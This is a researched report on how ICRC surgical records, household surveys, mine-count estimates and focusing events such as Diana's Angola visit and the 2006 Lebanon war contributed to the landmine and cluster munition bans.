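# How casualty data and focusing events helped ban landmines and cluster munitions

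## The weapons, the two treaties and the idea of a focusing event

Anti-personnel mines are explosives that a person sets off by stepping on, touching or coming near them. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open and scatter many small explosive submunitions, or bomblets, over an area. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 (the Ottawa Convention) prohibits anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits cluster munitions. Most of the world's states belong to the mine treaty, and over a hundred belong to the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and a few members have withdrawn.

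In the 1990s surgeons of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats war wounded and promotes the laws of war, used hospital records as evidence against mines. Diana, Princess of Wales, took the press to see mine victims in Angola in January 1997. In 2006 unexploded submunitions littered southern Lebanon, and several governments changed their minds about cluster munitions. It is hard to tell how much the evidence and the events contributed to the bans, because campaigns against both weapons were already running. The question now also interests people who worry about advanced AI, some of whom expect a "warning shot" to bring states to an agreement. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that draws the attention of governments and the public to extreme future risks.

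### How the weapons kill, during a war and after it

A blast mine is the simplest of these devices. A soldier buries it just below the surface, and when someone steps on it, the firing mechanism detonates the charge almost instantly under the leg. Around 5 kilograms of pressure, less than a toddler weighs, or 2 kilograms of pull on a tripwire is enough to set it off, according to *What is a landmine*, a page by the Swiss demining foundation FSD.

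Fragmentation mines wound people at a distance by throwing metal. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) describes three designs in *What is a mine?*. A directional mine faces the enemy's likely approach and is set off by a tripwire or a soldier's command. An omni-directional mine sits above ground in vegetation and sprays fragments in a full circle when someone trips a wire. A bounding mine lies buried until a footstep or tripwire triggers it, then springs into the air (about a metre, according to Landmine Monitor) and explodes.

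The victim sets off a landmine unless a soldier detonates it by command. The mechanism responds in the same way to an infantryman, a farmer or a child, and it can keep working for decades. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) reports that coalition forces breached the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003, but the same mines were still injuring and killing civilians years later.

Cluster munitions are designed to hit an area. In the textbook use, an attack on an airstrip, a cluster munition may leave hundreds of craters and delay the enemy for days, whereas a single large bomb leaves one crater that a repair crew can fill quickly. Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations, adds that armed forces have seldom kept to this use and have used the weapon against every kind of target. The attacker does not need to know exactly where the enemy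 is, and anyone else in the area is in the same danger.

Each submunition should explode when it lands, but some fail because they catch in foliage, come down on soft soil or a roof, or lose speed in the blast of earlier ones. They lie where they fell, often small and brightly coloured, and a touch can set them off. The ICRC puts the share that fails, known as the failure rate or dud rate, at between 1 and 40 per cent for explosive munitions in general, depending on the weapon and the conditions. In *The Time Is Now*, a 2007 article, Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who had also investigated cluster strikes for Human Rights Watch, writes that the United States and Britain used about two million submunitions in Iraq in 2003. A failure rate of 1 per cent would have left 20,000 of them unexploded, and a rate of 10 per cent would have left 200,000.

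A submunition that kills ten years after a war has malfunctioned, whereas a mine that does so is working as designed. Defenders of cluster munitions could therefore promise a more reliable weapon, and states that wanted to keep them proposed a reliability standard, such as a failure rate below one per cent, instead of a ban. The rough equivalent for mines was a mechanism that destroys or deactivates the mine after a time. The ICRC objects that weather, damage and shifting soil can make such mechanisms fail, and that anyone who steps on the mine while it is live can still set it off.

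### The law before the bans

No general treaty outlawed either weapon as such. Two older rules applied to both.

The rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers, goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive projectiles because they injured soldiers more than any military purpose required. The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring attackers to direct their fire at military targets. Article 51 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. Lawyers widely regard that article as customary law, which binds states that never signed the protocol.

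Opponents of mines could appeal to both rules, and the Red Cross surgeons' wound records were directly relevant to the one about suffering. Opponents of cluster munitions relied almost entirely on distinction. As Riordan explains, the fragments of a submunition injure a soldier much as the fragments of an ordinary shell do, so few people made the argument about suffering. Defenders replied that a commander could fire a cluster munition at a position that held only combatants without breaking the rule of distinction. They were right about the moment of attack, but their reply barely addresses the danger to a family that returns to the same field a year later.

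States had one forum for turning such complaints into specific rules, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its members add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon. The original three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. A fourth, in 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. A fifth, in 2003, covered explosive remnants of war, but it mainly requires clearance and warnings after the fighting and does not restrict which weapons states use. The protocol on mines restricted their use but did not ban them.

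CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and they can agree only to what the least willing state will accept. For example, at a meeting in November 2007, after years of discussion, they accepted a mandate on cluster munitions that committed them to "negotiate a proposal", with no promise that the proposal would be a treaty. In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, a detailed account of the negotiations, Borrie (2008) judges that even this was probably a response to competition from outside the CCW. Russia told the same meeting that it was not sure the subject was ripe for negotiation.

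Requiring consensus keeps the countries that own most of the weapons in the negotiations, and several allies of the United States valued the CCW for that reason. A treaty among willing states can go much further, but it leaves those countries out.

### From national restraint to treaty

Campaigners and sympathetic governments accepted that trade-off twice, for landmines and for cluster munitions. Each time, some states first adopted their own limits, the CCW then failed to produce a ban, and a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries pursued one outside it.

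| Step | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| National restraint | 1992: the United States suspends exports. 1995: Belgium passes a ban | First half of 2006: Belgium passes a ban. December 2007: Austria does the same |
| CCW falls short | 3 May 1996: a review conference ends with tighter rules on mines but no ban | November 2006: a review conference agrees only on more expert talks |
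| Willing states commit themselves | 5 October 1996: Ottawa Declaration | 23 February 2007: Oslo Declaration |
| States adopt the text | 18 September 1997, in Oslo | 30 May 2008, in Dublin |
| Signing opens | 3 December 1997, in Ottawa | 3 December 2008, in Oslo |
| Treaty enters into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

The place names are confusing. Canada started the Ottawa process and hosted the signing, but delegates negotiated and adopted the Ottawa treaty on landmines in Oslo. Norway started the Oslo process on cluster munitions ten years later. Delegates discussed that treaty at conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington before 107 governments adopted it in Dublin, and ministers returned to Oslo to sign it.

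Six non-governmental organisations launched an international campaign against landmines in 1992. Maslen and Herby, who both served on the ICRC's delegation in Oslo, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that there was widespread dismay when the CCW review closed in May 1996. At the closing session, Canada's ambassador announced a meeting of states that favoured a total ban. Fifty governments actively supported the meeting that October, according to Maresca (2009), and it committed them to work for a treaty as soon as possible. They had a text in less than a year, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa. At the first Oslo conference on cluster munitions, 46 of the 49 states present endorsed a declaration that aimed for a treaty by the end of 2008. They included France, Germany and Britain, which had used or produced the weapon. The treaty text was ready fifteen months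 after the declaration.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer any mine that explodes from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It allows anti-vehicle mines and directional mines that a soldier fires by command. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, however reliable they are in tests. It exempts anti-armour weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than 4 kilograms and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The campaign sharply criticised the convention's Article 21, which lets members fight alongside allies who still use cluster munitions.

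### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described government as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics briefly coincide in what Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who have kept a proposal ready try to push it through before the window closes.

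Statistics can open such a window, but Kingdon thought they often fall short, and that problems "need a little push". That push, in Kingdon's account, can come from a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or the personal experience of a policy maker (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Thomas Birkland, a co-author of that article, had found this description too loose to measure and in 1997 proposed a stricter definition. A potential focusing event is "sudden, relatively rare", and people can reasonably regard it as harmful or as a sign of harm to come. The harm falls on a definable place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract, and he looked for effects over the two years that followed.

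The Red Cross hospital records belong with Kingdon's statistics. Lebanon in 2006 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event closely. Diana's visit fits it badly because the organisers planned it and it harmed nobody; it looks more like Kingdon's powerful symbol. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) wanted to exclude symbols from the concept because they have no definite time and place, but the visit had both. Lebanon and the visit both fit a looser definition of a focusing event as a sudden, vivid event that draws public and official attention to a problem. However, this definition obscures a difference between them. Kingdon expected symbols to reinforce something already under way, so one should expect less of them than of a disaster.

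Kingdon's model is also harder to apply to a treaty, because he was describing one national government, where a single legislature can act while the window is open. A treaty needs dozens of governments, each with its own politics, and an event that dominates the news in London may get little attention in Moscow. The streams are still useful for sorting the evidence, but they give no reason to expect that an international window will open.

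It is harder to overstate an event's effect on policy if we ask whether policy changed afterwards, how the change came about, and whether it would have happened without the event.

Attention alone does not show that an event changed policy. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States fill the news and the political agenda, but often no law follows. When a law does follow, it may only send more money to existing programmes. For weapons, the evidence of change would be a concrete step such as a moratorium, a vote in parliament, a new negotiating mandate or a treaty signature.

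The route is the chain of people and decisions between the event and the change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Another event might instead embarrass one minister or discredit a technical claim that a government had relied on. Birkland describes how opponents try to slow this process until the alarm fades and the costs of acting become apparent.

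The hardest question to settle is whether the change would have come anyway. Birkland thinks events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. In her history of weapons treaties, Docherty finds that one or more of three conditions lay behind past agreements: documented harm to people, widespread public concern and declining military usefulness. Mines arguably met the third before any royal visit. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, knew of no operational advantage from laying them broadly, and in 1993 the Congressional Research Service called them a minor system in American doctrine. However, Docherty was arguing for a cluster munitions treaty, and she drew her conditions from cases in which states did reach agreement. Without a matching list of weapons that met the same conditions but escaped regulation, those conditions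 cannot show that a ban was coming anyway.

The Ottawa process began three months before Diana landed in Angola, so her visit cannot have started it. Belgium banned cluster munitions before the war in Lebanon. The visit and the war may still have brought in governments that would otherwise have stayed away, or brought them in sooner.

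## What Red Cross surgeons recorded about mine injuries

Around 1990 the ICRC had surgical teams in 13 hospitals in Asia and Africa, and its surgeons usually stayed for three or six months. They treated people with bullet, shell and mine wounds in the same wards, and noticed that mine victims had a few recognisable patterns of injury. The ICRC surgeon Robin Coupland and medical coordinator Adriaan Korver decided to count these injuries.

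### The 1991 study of 757 patients

In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, Coupland and Korver (1991) reviewed the records of everyone who came to two hospitals with a mine injury during one calendar year, 276 at one and 481 at the other. They left the hospitals unnamed to protect the ICRC's neutrality. For each patient they noted age, sex, the delay before admission, the parts of the body hurt, any amputation, the number of trips to the operating theatre and the units of blood transfused. They sorted the patients by how the mine had injured them, which they often learned from a phrase in the clinical notes such as "stood on a mine" and otherwise judged from the location of the wounds.

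Of the 757 patients, 201 had stepped on a buried mine. The explosion usually takes off the foot or part of the leg and drives earth and the remains of the foot upwards into the other leg, the arms and sometimes the genitals. The largest group, 369 people, had fragment wounds from a mine that went off near them. Their wounds were scattered, and injuries to the head, neck, chest or abdomen were common. Another 41 had been handling a mine when it exploded. Some had been digging up or defusing mines, some had been laying them (which patients usually denied), and some were children at play. Most of this group lost all or part of a hand, and ten of the 41 had eye injuries. The other 146 records had too little detail or were too ambiguous to classify.

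| | Stepped on a buried mine | Fragment wounds | Handling a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 201 | 369 | 41 |
| Mean operations per patient | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Patients who received blood | 151 | 51 | 5 |
| Mean units of blood per recipient | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Lower limbs amputated | 210 | 22 | 1 |
| Upper limbs amputated | 12 | 14 | 39 |

Surgeons in ICRC hospitals routinely operated twice on any serious wound. As Coupland explains in *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, a 1997 ICRC booklet, they cut away dead and dirty tissue, left the wound open under a dressing, and closed it four or five days later. An average of 2.5 operations is therefore close to the minimum, while 4.6 means that patients typically needed two or three more operations than the routine two. This is partly because a buried mine destroys muscle well above the visible wound, and the skin falls back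 into place, hiding the damage. Coupland and Korver attributed the extra operations to the difficulty of closing the stumps and saving the other leg.

The difference in blood use was larger still. Three-quarters of those who had stepped on a mine needed a transfusion, against about one in seven of those with fragment wounds. By the paper's figures, those who had stepped on a mine made up just over a quarter of the patients but used about 70 per cent of the blood. In a war zone, much of that blood came from patients' relatives, and the hospital had to test all of it for infections such as hepatitis and HIV.

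Some patients kept a leg through the explosion and lost it in hospital. To estimate how often this happened, Coupland and Korver took the total number of amputations and subtracted the traumatic ones, meaning the limbs that the mine itself had severed. (Surgeons had to operate on those stumps too, so the total already includes them.) They divided the remainder by the number of limbs that were injured but still attached when the patient arrived. For the legs of people who had stepped on a mine, this gives:

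(210 − 186) / 156 = 24 / 156 ≈ 15%

The same calculation for the legs of people with fragment wounds gives (22 − 4) / 398, or about 5 per cent. For the arms and hands of people who had handled a mine, it gives (39 − 33) / 20, or 30 per cent, but that figure is based on six limbs.

Surgeons still sort mine victims in this way. Neubert, Gaeth and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review*, found several later studies that used the 1991 classification. They also found that researchers who used it often reported only which pattern a patient had, and did not explain injuries that fell outside the three patterns. In the original study, almost one patient in five fitted none of them.

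### How many people lost both legs

Coupland and Korver's own data contradict their statement that the person who steps on a mine is "usually a bilateral amputee", someone who has lost both legs. Their table lists 210 amputated lower limbs among 201 patients, and their abstract states that these patients invariably lost at least one. Only nine of them, or 4.5 per cent, can therefore have lost both.

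Larger series give a somewhat higher figure, though still well below half. In Korver's 1996 study of 1,077 people who had stepped on mines, 122 (11 per cent) lost both legs. Smith, Devine and colleagues (2017), in *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, cite that study and also use the 1991 data, from which they put the share with more than one amputation at 10.4 per cent. Adding the 12 lost arms and hands to the 210 lost legs gives that figure if nobody lost more than two limbs. They compared it with injuries from improvised bombs in Afghanistan, where 70 of the 100 victims they treated had lost more than one limb.

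The remark in the 1991 paper was probably a misstatement of a finding that the table supports. The mines had severed 186 legs and injured another 156, a total of 342 damaged legs among 201 people. At least 141 of these people, or 70 per cent, must therefore have had injuries to both legs. Most often, a victim lost one leg and had wounds in the other. The ICRC's 1997 booklet drew on the study and printed the count of 210 limbs among 201 patients, but left the remark out.

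### The wound database

The study of two hospitals over one year included only mine victims, so it could not show whether mines were worse than other weapons. The ICRC had meanwhile begun to collect records that made this comparison possible. From January 1991, or July 1990 by one account, staff at its independent hospitals filled in a form for every war-wounded patient who died or left the surgical ward. The form recorded the cause of injury, the delay before admission, the size of the wounds, the number of operations, the units of blood, the days in hospital and whether the patient had lost one or both legs. The ICRC had designed the form to monitor its hospitals' work and only later used it to study weapons. By the time of *Hospital Workload for Weapon-Wounded Females*, a later analysis, the database held records of more than 56,000 patients.

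*Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) was an early report drawn from the database, which then covered 17,414 people wounded in the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan and held refined data on 3,264 people injured by anti-personnel mines. Surgeons had amputated one lower limb from 1,284 of these 3,264 (39.3 per cent) and both from 110 (3.4 per cent). The article lists 1,057 (32.4 per cent) as "noncombatant". It gives hospital mortality as 3.8 per cent, but the 143 deaths it reports are 4.4 per cent of 3,264.

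Coupland (1996), in *The Effect of Weapons*, then compared mines with other weapons. He included only patients who reached hospital within 24 hours, so that late treatment would not distort the comparison. The figures below are for the survivors.

| Cause of injury | Survivors | Mean days in hospital | Mean operations | Received blood | Lower limbs amputated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, bomb or grenade fragments | 2,584 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 14.2% | 55 |
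| Bullet | 2,311 | 18.1 | 2.1 | 16.4% | 19 |
| Any mine | 2,648 | 21.5 | 2.8 | 33.3% | 859 |
| Mine, leg amputated | 765 | 32.3 | 4.0 | 74.9% | 859 |

Coupland's argument relied on the bottom row, which he took to correspond broadly to people who had stepped on a buried mine. The comparison is not quite fair, because it compares mine victims who had lost a leg with all bullet patients, including those with a clean hole through the arm. Anyone who loses a leg needs more surgery, whatever the cause. The row for all mine victims avoids this problem. These victims still fared worse than bullet patients, but the gap was smaller. They spent about three more days in hospital, had less than one more operation, and were twice as likely to need blood.

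The number of leg amputations is harder to explain away. Mine victims were 35 per cent of the survivors but had 92 per cent of the leg amputations. A bullet or shell fragment may lead to the loss of a leg, but a small buried mine that works as designed nearly always does. The figures in the bottom row are unlikely to be just a product of how Coupland chose the group, because the 1991 study had mostly grouped patients by what had happened to them and still found 4.6 operations per patient among those who had stepped on a mine.

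Among patients who reached hospital, mortality was 3.9 per cent for mines, 4.2 per cent for fragments and about 5 per cent for bullets. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998), based on more patients from the same database, found no statistically significant difference between the three. Mortality was higher, at 6.2 per cent, among mine victims who lost a leg.

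The 1994 and 1996 reports give different amputation rates. In the 1994 report, about 43 per cent of mine victims had lost at least one leg, compared with 29 per cent of survivors in the 1996 report. The later analysis left out everyone who arrived after the first day and included victims of anti-tank mines. Either choice might lower the figure, but neither article gives enough detail to tell whether the two explain the whole gap. A reasonable estimate is that between three and four in ten lost a leg.

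Someone who had lost a leg to a mine typically spent a month in an ICRC hospital, which cost the organisation between $3,000 and $4,000. An artificial leg cost another $100 to $150, and a young, active person might wear one out every two years.

### Which weapons injured civilians

Critics of mines objected both to the severity of the wounds and to the fact that mines injured civilians as well as fighters. The best hospital evidence on the second point came after the treaty. Coupland and Samnegaard (1999), in *Effect of Conventional Weapons on Civilian Injuries*, studied the 18,877 patients in the database with wounds from bullets, fragments or mines between January 1991 and July 1998. ICRC staff never asked patients whether they were fighters, to avoid suspicion that the organisation was gathering military information. Coupland and Samnegaard therefore counted women and girls, boys under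 16 and men of 50 or over as civilians, and everyone else as combatants.

| Weapon | All hospitals: patients | Civilians | Kabul, within six hours: patients | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 8,432 | 18.7% | 699 | 39.1% |
| Shell, bomb or mortar fragments | 5,759 | 34.1% | 837 | 60.6% |
| Mine | 4,686 | 30.8% | 476 | 55.0% |

Civilians made up a much larger share of mine victims than of people with bullet wounds, a statistically significant difference. Their share was slightly higher still among people wounded by shells, bombs and mortars, yet no government was proposing to ban artillery. Coupland and Samnegaard thought the common factor was distance. A rifleman can see his target, but a gunner fires from far away and a minelayer has left before the victim arrives. Some of the men besieging Kabul reported kissing their rockets and shells before loading them, so that God would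 decide whom they hit.

The two right-hand columns come from the ICRC hospital in Kabul while the city was under siege. People hurt inside the city usually reached the hospital within an hour. Few wounded from the forces outside arrived within six hours, so the six-hour limit mostly selects patients from the city's side. With the same weapons and the same counting rule, the civilian share among mine victims rose from 31 to 55 per cent. The two hospitals in the 1991 study also differed, with about 13 per cent non-combatants at one and 30 per cent at the other. The civilian share in hospital records depends heavily on where the hospital is, so 31 per cent is not a fixed property of the weapon.

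### Who was missing from the records

Coupland estimated that fewer than one in ten casualties in these wars reached an ICRC hospital. The figures cover only those patients and are biased in several directions.

Many of the worst injured died before they reached a hospital, so hospital records understate the death rate. Only a quarter of mine victims got to an ICRC hospital within six hours, and 15 per cent travelled for more than three days. The ICRC kept a separate registry of mine incidents, which included people who had died on the spot. By November 1996 it listed 1,568 dead among 9,384 casualties, or 17 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the wound database and under 1 per cent in the 1991 study. The registry wasn't a random sample either, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The patients who survived the journey probably also had milder injuries than the average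 mine victim, since people who had lost both legs were likely to be among the first to bleed to death.

This distortion is greatest for fragmentation mines. A bounding mine kills almost everyone who sets it off, so most of the patients surgeons saw with wounds from these mines had been standing further away. The low averages for fragment wounds (2.5 operations, few amputations) leave out the people the mines harmed most.

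People with light wounds often got treatment locally, so they are missing from the hospital records. Their absence raises the averages for surgery, blood transfusion and amputation. This bias also affects the fragment group more, because fragment wounds range from a scratch to a fatal injury. Hardly anyone who steps on a blast mine treats the injury at home, so the averages for that group should be closer to the truth.

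Delay also makes mines look more destructive than they are. Wounds become infected after about six hours, and a tourniquet tied too high and left on too long can destroy a limb that a surgeon would have saved. Some amputations in the 1991 study were therefore caused partly by the long journey to hospital, and about 29 per cent of its patients took more than a day to arrive. Coupland's 24-hour limit in 1996 removed part of this effect. The 1991 study also had a small bias in the other direction, because it excluded patients who discharged themselves. They most often left because they refused an amputation on cultural or religious grounds, and had they stayed, the count of lost limbs would have been slightly higher.

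Counting all men between 16 and about 50 as combatants lowers the civilian share, because it includes any farmer, trader or refugee of that age. Women, boys and older men who did fight were wrongly counted as civilians, but Coupland and Samnegaard judged that there were fewer of them. Their data put 3,241 mine victims in the "combatant" group. If a quarter of those men were civilians, the civilian share would rise from 31 to 48 per cent. The ICRC booklet cites a Cambodian finding that only 27 per cent of males injured by mines had been taking part in military activities. Coupland also thought that civilians had more trouble finding transport to a first-aid post or hospital, which would lower their recorded share further.

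Giannou (1997), the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign against mines, listed the claim that most victims are civilians among the "fictions" about the subject in *Antipersonnel landmines*. He wrote that most victims are military during most conflicts, and that afterwards nearly all are civilians or people clearing mines. The hospital records come largely from wartime, so they provide little information about injuries in the years after a conflict.

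The severity figures, such as the number of operations a severed leg requires, do not depend on who the patient was, so they hold even if the civilian share was misjudged. In *Antipersonnel mines*, Coupland (1997) complained that the focus on women and children had drawn attention away from soldiers, whom the rule against unnecessary suffering exists to protect.

### What military surgeons had measured

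Armies had long kept records of their wounded and, unlike the ICRC, could count those who died before reaching surgeons. *Battle casualties* (Melsom, Farrar and Volkers, 1975) describes 80 casualties among the Sultan of Oman's forces, most of them from explosive devices, whom a British field surgical team looked after. Seven died before reaching the surgeons. Of the 73 who arrived alive, 56 per cent had major injuries and all but two survived.

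Military surgeons had also written about mine injuries. Coupland and Korver cite a 1981 report on mine injuries and levels of amputation among soldiers in northern Thailand, and a 1988 article on 21 years of mine injuries. But Coupland and Russbach objected that military authors either left mines out or discussed them only as a cause of combat casualties. They argued that others might have recognised the problem sooner if those authors had raised the alarm about victims outside the fighting.

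Army surgeons want to know how many of the wounded will survive and how to treat the next one. Judged by survival alone, mines look like ordinary weapons, and the ICRC's own mortality figures are consistent with this. According to Coupland, doctors had until recently regarded mine injuries as the same as any others from conventional weapons, and they saw the difference only when they had to operate on large numbers of them. Red Cross surgeons kept their patients until discharge because there was no better hospital to send them to, and ran limb-fitting workshops for many of them afterwards. They therefore recorded how many weeks patients spent in bed, how much blood they needed and how many lost legs, and could compare these figures across weapons because the same hospitals treated every kind of wound.

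Mines also kept injuring people after the fighting moved on. After the communist government in Kabul fell in April 1992, refugees began to return to Afghanistan, and the number of mine victims reaching the ICRC's hospitals across the border in Pakistan doubled from 50 to 100 a month. The share of women among them rose from 2 to 6 per cent, and the share of children from 14 to 25 per cent.

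## Counting victims and mines outside the hospitals

In 1992 the ICRC's hospitals in Pakistan received a hundred mine victims a month, but only those who had survived the blast, found transport and crossed a border. Nobody knew how many other Afghans had been killed or injured by mines. Anyone who wanted to describe mines as a danger to whole populations had to estimate that number or survey households.

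### Scaling up from patients

The quickest estimate divides the number of patients by the share of victims who reach hospital. A hundred patients a month is 1,200 a year. Coupland thought that fewer than one in ten casualties in these wars got to an ICRC hospital. If the share was exactly one in ten, the total is:

1,200 / 0.10 = 12,000 victims a year

If only 5 per cent got there, the total doubles:

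1,200 / 0.05 = 24,000 victims a year

Coupland gave only an upper limit for the share, so 12,000 is a minimum, and the hospital records don't give a maximum. A true share of 15 per cent would lower the first total by 4,000, but a share of 5 per cent would raise it by 12,000. Both sums leave out the ICRC's hospital in Kabul and assume that mine victims reached hospital as often as other wounded people.

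The larger total looks too high beside the ICRC's estimate for the whole world, which Giannou gave in 1997 as 24,000 killed and wounded a year, since Afghanistan is very unlikely to have accounted for all of them. But Giannou thought the world estimate was conservative, and 1992 was unusual because refugees were going home across mined land. The world estimate is also not an independent check, because the ICRC based it partly on hospital and limb-fitting records.

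### Cambodia's surgical logbooks

In 1991 Asia Watch, now part of Human Rights Watch, and Physicians for Human Rights tried to do this for all of Cambodia. The small team they sent included Eric Stover, a human rights investigator; Rae McGrath, an engineer who had founded the Mines Advisory Group; and James Cobey, an orthopaedic surgeon trained in epidemiology. In *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, an interview published by Physicians for Human Rights, Cobey recalled that he wanted numbers while Stover wanted testimony.

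The team visited government, charity and ICRC hospitals, talked to nurses and read roughly two years of surgical logbooks to see how many operations were for mine injuries. They then scaled up their counts to the whole country, using estimates of Cambodia's population and its number of hospitals. Their best-known result was that mines had injured one in every 236 Cambodians.

It is not entirely clear what the figure measures. Cobey described it as the share of people who had stepped on a mine and ended up in hospital, but Deseret News took it to be the share who were missing a limb. The newspaper's interpretation fits the numbers better. According to Physicians for Human Rights' *Cambodia*, the investigators estimated that there were some 35,000 amputees. Multiplying that by 236 gives about 8.3 million, roughly the country's population at the time.

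On either reading, the figure leaves out the dead. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the investigators estimated that at least 6,000 Cambodians lost limbs to mines in 1990 alone and that almost as many bled to death. But multiplying by the number of hospitals would overstate the total if the hospitals the team visited were busier than the rest.

The resulting report, Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991), circulated in several languages. It gave campaigners, who had previously had casualty figures only for hospital wards, a figure for the whole country.

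### Asking households

A household survey can find mine victims who never saw a doctor. Interviewers visit every home in a chosen place and ask whether a mine has hurt or killed anyone who lived there. Two teams published such surveys in September 1995.

The smaller one covered parts of central Mozambique. Ascherio, Biellik and colleagues (1995), in *Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique*, reported on interviews that a Physicians for Human Rights team carried out in March 1994 in the province of Manica and the sub-district of Metuchira. They found 8.1 mine casualties for every 1,000 living people in Manica and 16.7 in Metuchira. Manica had 3.2 amputees per 1,000 people and Metuchira 2.3, several times as many as hospital data had suggested. (One in 236, the Cambodian figure, is 4.2 per 1,000.)

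Forty-eight per cent of the Mozambican victims had died, compared with about 4 per cent of mine patients in the ICRC's hospitals. The hospital records did not include people who died before treatment.

*Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995) was a much larger study. Between May 1994 and March 1995, interviewers covered 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique, with 174,489 people in 32,904 households. In each community they went from house to house until they reached their quota. They asked about injuries, land, livestock, food, debts and attempts to remove mines. They then held discussion groups with survivors and checked local prices and farming patterns with people who knew the area.

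The households reported 2,100 victims, or 12 per 1,000 people, which falls between the two Mozambican rates. About 6 per cent of households had at least one victim, rising to 22 per cent in parts of Afghanistan. A third of the victims died in the blast. In Mozambique, the survey found that an average blast killed 1.45 people and wounded 1.27, so just over half of those hit died, which is close to what Ascherio and colleagues found there.

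| | Afghanistan | Bosnia | Cambodia | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities surveyed | 37 | 66 | 38 | 65 |
| Households that mines had driven out or kept from returning | 7% | no separate figure | 22% | 2% |
| Extra land the sample could farm without mines | 88–200% | 11% | 135% | 3.6% |
| Households that had tried to remove mines | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |

These questions revealed losses that surgeons could not have recorded. Afghan nomads said mines had killed nearly 35,000 of their animals, an average of 24 per household, worth about $2,900 at local prices. To pay for treatment, 61 per cent of Cambodian victims had gone into debt, as had 84 per cent of victims among Afghan residents and refugees. The odds of having a victim were about four times as high for families who tried to clear mines themselves, and the victim was usually someone other than the person who had touched the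 mine.

The survey's Afghan sites were only in provinces the team could easily reach, and Andersson and colleagues warned against reading the results as complete national pictures. In Bosnia, soldiers were still fighting, some informants refused to talk, and one team was detained for three days. People in mined areas also had a reason to overstate their losses, since doing so might bring aid. Some of the article's totals are inconsistent too, with 54,554 animals lost in the abstract and 57,339 in the text.

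The reported rise in casualties should have been interpreted more cautiously. In the Afghan, Cambodian and Mozambican samples, households recalled 195 cases from 1980 to 1983 and 610 from 1990 to 1993. Andersson and colleagues concluded that incidence had more than doubled. Some of that increase may be real, but people forget older events, and a family that had died out or moved away by 1994 could not report its casualties.

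Surveys helped show who the victims were, because interviewers could ask what a person had been doing when the mine exploded. Ascherio and colleagues classed 68 per cent of the Mozambican victims as civilians. In Bosnia more than half the incidents happened during military activity, whereas in the other three countries most happened while people were farming, herding or walking. In POV's *The Horror of Landmines*, a surgeon who had treated 1,950 mine victims says 93 per cent were civilians. The percentage varies between countries, as Giannou's distinction between wartime and peacetime victims would suggest.

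### A hundred million mines

The surveys appeared alongside a much more famous estimate that 110 million mines lay in the ground worldwide. Andersson and colleagues repeated it themselves. *The Consequence of Land Mines on Public Health*, a 1996 article by Kakar, Bassani and colleagues, mostly World Health Organization officials, gave the same total across 64 countries. *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave a figure of 120 million in 71 countries.

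The figures trace back to United Nations documents and to the U.S. State Department's *Hidden Killers* (1994), a report to Congress first published in 1993. The 1993 edition gave totals by country, and Jody Williams, the coordinator of the international campaign, quoted several of them: 10 million mines in Afghanistan, 9 million in Angola, 4.5 million in Cambodia and 5 to 10 million in Iraq, according to Green Left's *Landmines*. Campaigners also used the 1993 edition as a source for their own long study, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (1993).

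Nobody had surveyed most of these countries. Eric Newsom, a State Department official, later admitted that people had been making "best guesses based on very little hands-on knowledge and experience" (*New US Estimate of Scale of Landmines Crisis*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998). Even for Cambodia, where deminers were already working, the guesses ranged from 4 million to 10 million. In 1999, the campaign conceded in the first edition of its annual report, Landmine Monitor, that official estimates had ranged from 60 million to 200 million and had become "reality" through repetition.

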